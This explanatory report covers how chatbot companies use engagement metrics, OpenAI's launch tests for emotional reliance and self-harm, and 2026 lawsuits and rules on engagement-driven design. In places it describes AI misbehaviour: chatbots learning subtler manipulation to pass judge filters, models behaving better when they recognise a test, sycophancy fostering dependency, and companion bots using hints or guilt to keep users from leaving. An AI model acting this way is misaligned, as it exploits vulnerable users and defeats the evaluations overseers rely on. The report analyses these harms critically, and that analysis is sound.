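Repeated attempts can also teach a model to pass the test without removing the problem. This is more likely when the check is part of the training process. In the booking simulation, for example, the judge filters led the chatbot to subtler manipulation. Tests that were not used in training help. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote several alignment tests after training had finished. In one set of tests for jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training), half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to create training data. The company could test for flattery or emotional reliance in the same way.

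A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the real work that OpenAI based the simulation on. Those figures are a reason not to rely on simulations alone, although they don't show how often a model would recognise a simulated lonely user.

Thresholds can also creep upward. Many companies ship a change only if their main metric does at least as well as before, so each release sets the floor for the next one. In the invented example, requiring each new version to match the current one raises hook by about 0.56 standard deviations per release. After five releases, hook is up by 2.8 standard deviations, on the same assumptions as in the earlier flattery example. Hook rises more slowly than it does under ranking, but a company that never ranked its versions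 could still end up with a very clingy chatbot. Keeping the floor fixed avoids most of this increase.

A pass-or-fail check also does little if the people choosing among the passing versions care about the metric. A product manager with a bonus for daily users will notice which version has the most. If the manager's preferences correlate with the metric at even 0.5, hook rises by roughly half as much as it would if the company ranked versions by the metric. The company could show the team only "pass" or "fail" and keep the figures with a separate group, but it would also have to stop tying pay to the metric.

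Averages can hide harm to a small group. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. At the 910 million weekly users reported in early 2026, that would be about 1.4 million people. If a new version led another 0.15% of users to become attached and double their use, average use would rise by only 0.15%, which is too little to exceed any sensible ceiling.

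If the standard deviation of use equals its mean, an ordinary A/B test would need about 7 million people in each group to detect that rise reliably. If researchers could correctly identify attached users and compare their numbers, they would need about 16,000. So a company worried about a rare harm should count the people affected. In practice the count would be less precise, because any method of identifying them will wrongly include some others.

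OpenAI has a method for estimating rare failures before release. Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the final response in each, and counted the responses that broke its rules. OpenAI predicted that forbidden responses on mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. The method lets the company find bad responses without any user having to see them. But it replaces only one response in each conversation, so it can't show how months of using the new model would change someone.

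### Guardrails and holdout groups

Companies that run A/B tests often already use pass-or-fail checks, called guardrail metrics. A test might have one main metric that decides the winner and several guardrails, such as crashes, loading time and complaints, that must not get worse. Many consumer products use engagement as the main metric. The proposal would make engagement a guardrail and let something else decide the winner.

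A guardrail's exact rule matters. The easiest rule to satisfy is that the test must find no statistically significant decline, because a small enough test will rarely find one. A stricter rule asks for evidence that any decline is smaller than a set margin:

pass if the lower end of the confidence interval is above −margin

Suppose the margin is 2% and weekly returns appear to fall by 0.5%. If the estimate is accurate to within 1 percentage point, the true fall is probably no more than 1.5%, and the version passes. If it is accurate only to within 3 points, the fall could be as large as 3.5%, so the version fails the stricter rule, although it would pass the easier one.

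Guardrails in a two-week test can't catch harms that develop slowly, so some platforms keep long-run holdout groups, which are random sets of users who go without new changes for months or years. In Facebook's experiment with its quality measures, the effect on activity reversed between one month and two years, which a short test would have missed.

A chatbot company could keep a small group of users on an older version for a year, then invite people from that group and people using the current version to do some tasks without AI. It could also compare how many people in each group had become emotionally reliant on the chatbot. This check comes too late to block a release, but it can lead the company to undo one.

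Holdouts have drawbacks too. The company must keep running an old model, and it can't fairly withhold fixes for serious safety problems. If the two groups differ after a year of updates, the result won't show which update was responsible. People who quit before the final test won't take it unless the company tracks them down, so a version that drove away its unhappiest users could look better than it was.

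### OpenAI's launch tests

OpenAI has published more figures from harm checks than most companies. After the GPT-4o rollback, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as "launch blocking", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. OpenAI wrote that the update had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", so a good sycophancy test has to cover more than compliments. But neither of the system cards (safety reports on new models) it published for GPT-5.6 has a section on sycophancy, so outsiders can't tell from them what result would have stopped the launch.

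In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. By GPT-5.1, OpenAI described the test as part of its safety review before release, used to check that the model does not produce anything that breaks the company's rules on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". Windows Central reported that an update in autumn 2025 had raised the rate of acceptable responses from 50% to 97%.

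OpenAI has since made the test harder. A simulated user now holds a long conversation with the model, reacting to its messages in ways designed to draw out bad responses. The score is the share of the model's messages that follow the rules. The table combines results from the July card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update. Scores are best compared within the same card.

| Card | Model | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
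|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 85.6% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 96.1% | 90.1% |

In August, the share of messages that broke the rules on emotional reliance rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. In the new model's system card, OpenAI called it "largely comparable" to the old one on these tests, with self-harm as the only significant decline, and explained elsewhere that "comparably" means no statistically significant difference. Requiring only that is the easier of the two guardrail rules to pass, and successive releases could each pass it while the scores got steadily worse.

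Small differences in the failure rate per message also add up over a conversation. If failures were independent, about a tenth of ten-message conversations would contain at least one failure at the old rate, and about a third would at the new rate. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, and the simulated users are deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see far fewer.

The decline on self-harm was statistically significant, yet OpenAI still released the model. It said that undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance had not increased in live experiments, and that it would look into why the two kinds of test gave different results. The live results are a better reason to overrule a warning than users liking the model, which was OpenAI's reason with GPT-4o, because the live experiments measured the harm itself. But live experiments can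 easily miss a rare harm. The decision also shows that the test was not a strict gate. OpenAI describes its safety evaluations in general as "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment" in a passage quoted by Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6 give no pass mark for emotional reliance, but the company uses firmer limits for other risks. It introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations that GPT-6 Astra models had to pass before wider internal use. The Astra card lists numerical thresholds beside some tests of dangerous biological knowledge, such as 31% on a virology test.

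Later models did better or about as well. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, while the smaller GPT-6 models showed no significant change from their predecessors. OpenAI also reports that its newer voice model scored 0.91 for emotional reliance on separate spoken tests, up from 0.72 for the earlier one.

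All these tests measure what the model writes, but someone could become attached to a chatbot that never breaks a rule, simply because it is patient and always available. A fuller harm check would also include asking a sample of users, over time, about their friendships and how hard they would find it to stop using the chatbot.

### Civic AI and "good enough"

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, thinks that companies can't solve the problem by looking for a better number to maximise. In an interview published by archive.tw (2026), Tang said that when some platforms began to measure how much their users attacked each other, the algorithms showed people only views they already shared. The result was "Less visible fighting, but a more fractured society". Tang argued that each new metric brings a new side effect, and that designers who replace metrics one at a time can't keep up.

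Tang and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford, propose an alternative in their project *Civic AI*, which has its official page at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. They base it on the ethics of care and divide it into six parts, or "packs". One of its principles is "enoughness", which the institute's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* describes as a logic of sufficiency.

The Civic AI project uses metrics for "sufficiency, not maximisation", and each community that uses a system decides what counts as good enough. Once the system reaches that level, trying to raise the score further risks the gaming that the project wants to avoid. Each pack has one main public measure.

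| Measure | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Representation gap | Which affected groups are missing from the record? |
| Promise fidelity | What share of important obligations have an owner and proper authority, and are kept on their published terms? |
| Verified execution rate | What share of audited decisions or releases stayed within agreed limits? |
| Trust-under-loss | After something went wrong, did the repair leave people trusting the system more? |
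| Bridge index | Do different groups take part in decisions and support them? |
| Exit readiness | Could the system shut down or hand over on schedule without harming anyone's rights? |

None of these is an engagement or demand metric. Exit readiness is close to the opposite of retention, because a product that people can't do without would score badly on it. A company using the framework could still set a minimum level of use, but Civic AI doesn't require one.

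The most useful part of the proposal may be who sets the thresholds. In the scheme Civic AI describes, citizens' assemblies and similar bodies would slowly agree the limits and the conditions for a pause. Developers could then move fast within those limits, and a system that broke them would automatically return to an earlier state. This would make it harder for a product team to move a threshold just because its favourite version had failed.

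Civic AI doesn't suggest any numerical thresholds, so its advice is hard to test. A community might also set bad rules. The users of a companion app, for example, could approve the warmth that keeps them coming back, and many of the people who campaigned for GPT-4o probably would have. The project also doesn't entirely rule out training on its own measures, since it allows support from opposed groups to inform how developers tune a model.

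### Comparing gates with rewards

No published experiment appears to have tested whether users fare better with a chatbot trained on an engagement metric or with one that only had to pass a check on that metric. Han and colleagues compared different weights on hearts, but they did not test hearts as a pass-or-fail check or measure users' welfare. The case for pass-or-fail checks therefore rests on arithmetic like the example above and on the known failures of rewarding engagement.

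A fair trial could extend the one proposed earlier for measuring lost skill by comparing three versions of the chatbot instead of two. The company would train the first to increase return visits. It would use expert judgement to choose the second from versions that met a minimum rate of return visits, and the third without that requirement. Researchers would test what people could do without AI, and ask how lonely they were and whether they were glad of the time they had spent with the chatbot. Comparing the second and third versions would show whether the minimum helps, since expert judgement might already reject versions that people would abandon.

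## Lawsuits and rules that treat engagement targets as a design fault

Companies have mostly decided for themselves how to use engagement metrics. In 2026, American courts and state governments began to pressure them, first over social media feeds and then over chatbots. So far the resulting orders and agreements mainly change features, such as late-night access, and contain little about what a company may train its systems to maximise.

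### From content to design

US law makes it hard to sue a platform over what people post there. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of its users' posts, and the First Amendment limits how the government can regulate speech. So parents whose daughter saw hundreds of posts about extreme dieting have a weak case if they sue over the posts themselves.

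Lawyers have tried to get around this by suing over the product, arguing that endless feeds and autoplaying videos can hook a child whatever the posts are about. In a Los Angeles case that went to trial in early 2026, the companies asked the judge to dismiss the claims on free-speech grounds, and the plaintiff's lawyers replied that they were suing over product design (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026).

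Design can't be fully separated from content, because an endless feed hooks people only if the content interests them. But the company builds the scrolling and the ranking itself, so it can't blame its users for them.

In a lawsuit over design, a company's metrics and internal research also become evidence, though they would matter little in a dispute about a single post. The jury in a negligence case decides whether the company took reasonable care, which depends partly on what the company knew. A target for time spent shows what a team was trying to achieve, and an internal study of unhappy teenagers shows that someone had warned the team.

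Usage figures can also help the defence. The plaintiff in Los Angeles said endless feeds had harmed her, and YouTube answered that she had watched Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for an average of about one minute a day, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026).

### The verdicts of 2026

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman the court identified as K.G.M., said that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had made her addicted to Instagram and YouTube, and that the addiction had worsened her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial. Meta and YouTube argued that her problems came mainly from other causes, including divorce and verbal abuse in her family (MLex, 2026).

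Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury internal documents in which executives discussed the products' effects on children. He also showed emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg set goals for large increases in the time people spent on the products. Zuckerberg testified that Meta once had such goals but had since changed its approach.

On 25 March 2026 the jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the risks. It awarded $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Liable in Social Media Addiction Trial*. Their shares, $4.2 million and $1.8 million, are small for companies of their size, but many other plaintiffs have similar claims. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, and in July both companies appealed.

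The finding concerned two products and one person. The jury didn't have to decide whether setting a target for time spent is wrongful in itself, and a company with no such target could lose a similar case if its design were careless enough.

A second jury, in New Mexico, ordered Meta to pay $375 million the same month. It found that the company had knowingly damaged the mental health of children and had hidden what it knew about adults sexually exploiting them through its apps. In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, added $567 million and ordered changes to the product (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, Associated Press). Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution.

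The comparison with pollution fits the economics fairly well, since a factory that doesn't pay for the harm its smoke causes will emit too much. But nobody can yet measure how much of a teenager's distress came from a feed, whereas a regulator can measure a factory's smoke.

Biedscheid limited under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and also ordered warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots. The order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline for Meta. Meta said that it would appeal and that it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

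A cap on hours limits engagement, but companies still have an incentive to increase use up to the cap. A teenager who spends 30 hours a month on Instagram could triple that before reaching it.

### Meta's settlement with the states

Also in August, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. Less than ten days later, the company settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) says the central allegation concerned harmful features that drive compulsive use. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement contains no finding about its engagement targets.

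*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that under the settlement Meta will restrict teenagers' access and notifications at night, limit their daily time, hide like counts from them by default, and prompt them to pause. Meta must also offer them a chronological feed and, within a year, develop a way to tell children, teenagers and adults apart. Meta says direct messages are exempt from the time limits, so teenagers can still reach their friends.

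The settlement hides like counts by default but leaves the chronological feed as an option. Far more of Meta's users had like counts hidden when that was the default than when they had to opt in. If teenagers respond to the feed setting in the same way, few will switch to the chronological feed, and most will keep seeing posts ranked by the algorithm.

The settlement also doesn't address infinite scroll, as Jennifer King of Stanford told Bansal and Hendrix. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that advertising gives Meta its incentive to hold young people's attention, and that the settlement leaves this incentive in place. The group estimates that paying about $17 billion over ten years would cost Meta roughly ten days' profit each year. The argument about incentives is fair, but it leaves out the claims that individuals and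 school districts are still pursuing.

About $5 billion of the money depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments. If they do, Meta will also tighten its own limits. Tying the rivals together makes some sense, because companies might otherwise fear losing teenagers to apps without limits. But Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, objects that a company is in effect paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors, and reports finding no precedent for it. Under a similar arrangement in TikTok's later settlement with Alabama, the state gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle.

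An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. This is more than outsiders usually get, and would probably let the auditor find out what Meta's ranking system maximises. But the auditor's job is to check whether Meta has carried out the agreed changes. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness, but otherwise doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The reports will apparently be confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit.

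### Complaints against chatbot makers

The chatbot cases are at an earlier stage, and most of what follows is allegation. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem like real people and to keep him engaged. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families, so no jury decided whether the design was at fault.

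That same month Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots drew children into sharing private thoughts, exposed them to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. The company said safety was its priority. It had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, the state calls ChatGPT dangerous, blames it for users' suicides and for contributing to mass shootings, and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to guide other plaintiffs and legislators whether or not Florida wins.

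Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October. They filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of saying its products were safe when they were not. The states' examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with violence or suicide.

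The states cite the sycophancy of some models and their imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users, raise engagement and "build dependency", in Bernard and Hendrix's summary. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* describes the states as arguing that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust and then abused that trust. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend".

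OpenAI replied that its protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders, go beyond those of many other AI products, although no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry rather than one company.

The states could win without proving anything about training. To show that a company misled parents about safety, they need its public statements and evidence of the danger, whether it came from a reward for return visits or from carelessness. To prove that OpenAI deliberately built dependency, they will need records like the A/B results for HH, the version of GPT-4o that people reportedly returned to more often.

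| Case | Stage reached | What a court or jury has found about the design |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube | Verdict, under appeal | Both companies were negligent and failed to warn |
| New Mexico against Meta | Verdict and order; Meta plans to appeal | Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health |
| State coalition against Meta | Settled | Nothing |
| Garcia against Character.AI | Settled | Nothing |
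| Florida and eight other states against OpenAI | Complaints filed | Nothing so far |

### What different rules forbid

A rule against engagement-driven design can forbid an objective, a technique or an outcome. Suppose one company trains its chatbot on return visits but happens to produce a brisk, useful assistant, while another trains only on experts' ratings but produces a clingy chatbot that many users become dependent on. A ban on engagement objectives would apply only to the first company, and a rule about outcomes would apply only to the second. A ban on a specific technique, such as guilt-tripping users who say goodbye, would apply to the second company only if its chatbot did that.

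| Rule | What it targets | What it forbids or requires |
|---|---|---|
| China's draft rules on human-like AI (December 2025) | Objective | Forbids making addiction or dependence a design goal |
| California's AB 1064 (vetoed in 2025) | Objective, among other things | Would have kept children from chatbots that could put engagement ahead of safety |
| Washington State's House Bill 2225 (2026) | Technique | Forbids manipulative ways of prolonging a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot |
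| California's SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Technique | Requires disclosures, break reminders for minors and a protocol for suicidal users |
| EU AI Act | Technique and outcome together | Forbids manipulation that distorts people's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm |
| EU Digital Services Act | Outcome | Requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks, including to well-being |

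An early version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more engagement or use, but legislators removed that passage. The law now requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night may never see this reminder. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but only over the duties the law contains.

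AB 1064 came closer to regulating the training reward itself. The bill would have prohibited chatbots for children that could foreseeably, among other things, optimise engagement in a way that overrides safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared that such broad restrictions could amount to a total ban on minors using these products.

The techniques listed in Washington's bill closely resemble those in the experiments on companion apps. They include excessive praise meant to foster attachment, and acting lonely or abandoned when a user tries to leave. A regulator can test for these by talking to the chatbot. But the most effective reply in the goodbye experiment was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say, which involves neither praise nor distress. A company that filtered out the listed techniques but still trained on session length could end up with a chatbot that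 uses such hints.

The EU's ban on manipulation has a different gap, because its threshold is "significant harm". The replies in that experiment kept people for about an extra minute, which falls far short of that threshold even if a product does it to millions of people.

In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok was in breach of the Digital Services Act because of its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok rejected the findings, which are not a ruling. The Commission said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It was in effect faulting TikTok for not treating these engagement metrics as a warning. It said TikTok might have to change the recommender as well as add breaks.

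### The free-expression objection

Platforms argue that ranking a feed is free speech, just as a newspaper editor's choice of front-page story is, even when the editor picks a murder to sell more copies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court agreed that choosing which posts to show can be protected expression. But the Court left open whether this protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no content standards. A feed ranked purely by predicted engagement might therefore have the weakest claim to protection. Real feeds nearly always include rules about quality or safety too, so their owners can argue that the ranking expresses a judgement.

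Courts are still deciding how far the law can regulate design. California restricts feeds that use minors' personal data, and Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) challenges those restrictions in federal court. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some critics of the Meta settlement think several of its terms would be unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them. Haley Hinkle of the children's advocacy group Fairplay argues instead that Meta admitted the law can regulate design by asking a court to approve the terms. That seems too strong, since people often settle on terms that nobody could have forced on them.

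Nearly all these protections apply only to minors, so companies have to work out who is a minor, which can mean checking adults' ages too. Techdirt's *Meta’s $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026) argues that the settlement harms all users by building age checks and age gates into the platforms. Someone looking for help with an abusive parent, for example, may have good reason not to identify themselves. A limit on what companies may reward could apply to everyone, so it would not need age checks.

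Such a limit might also intrude less on speech, because it wouldn't dictate what a chatbot says. A company could reply that it decides what its chatbot will say by choosing the reward, much as a publisher shapes a newspaper by choosing its editor. No court seems to have settled this.

### Proving how a company trained its model

Even a clear ban on engagement rewards would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't tell from a chatbot's behaviour which reward or instruction produced it. Lawyers can demand internal documents once a case gets far enough. But cases often settle before then, and a settlement can leave the documents sealed.

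The records may also mislead. A company that trains on expert ratings and then releases whichever version people return to most can truthfully say that retention was never part of the reward. A useful ban would have to cover release decisions, and an investigator would need test results for the versions the company rejected as well as the one it shipped.

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can require the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms without first winning a lawsuit. The Center for Digital Democracy wants to shift the burden of proof, so that a company whose system reaches a disproportionate share of minors would have to show that it isn't using prohibited practices on them. This would help in cases where only the company has the evidence, but it is difficult to prove that something never happened, and small companies might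 find it too expensive to try.

Another approach is to restrict the data platforms can use. EPIC, an American privacy group, proposes that platforms shape feeds only from preferences users have expressly stated, unless an adult opts in to a feed driven by engagement. Personalising a feed for engagement would be much harder without records of what each person lingered on, but a platform could still run A/B tests and keep whichever design people used most.

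China's draft comes closest to regulating the training signal. Besides forbidding dependence as a design goal, the version published for comment in December 2025 would bar providers from training on users' interaction data without their separate consent, unless another law allowed it. Chai's labels, which recorded whether the user kept writing, were this kind of data. But many users will agree to whatever terms they must accept to use the app. The company may then train on their conversations, and the consent rule doesn't restrict what that training rewards.

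None of these rules expressly forbids a company from using return visits as a training signal for a chatbot, or from releasing the version that brings users back most often. A company could comply with SB 243 by adding the required reminders and still do both.
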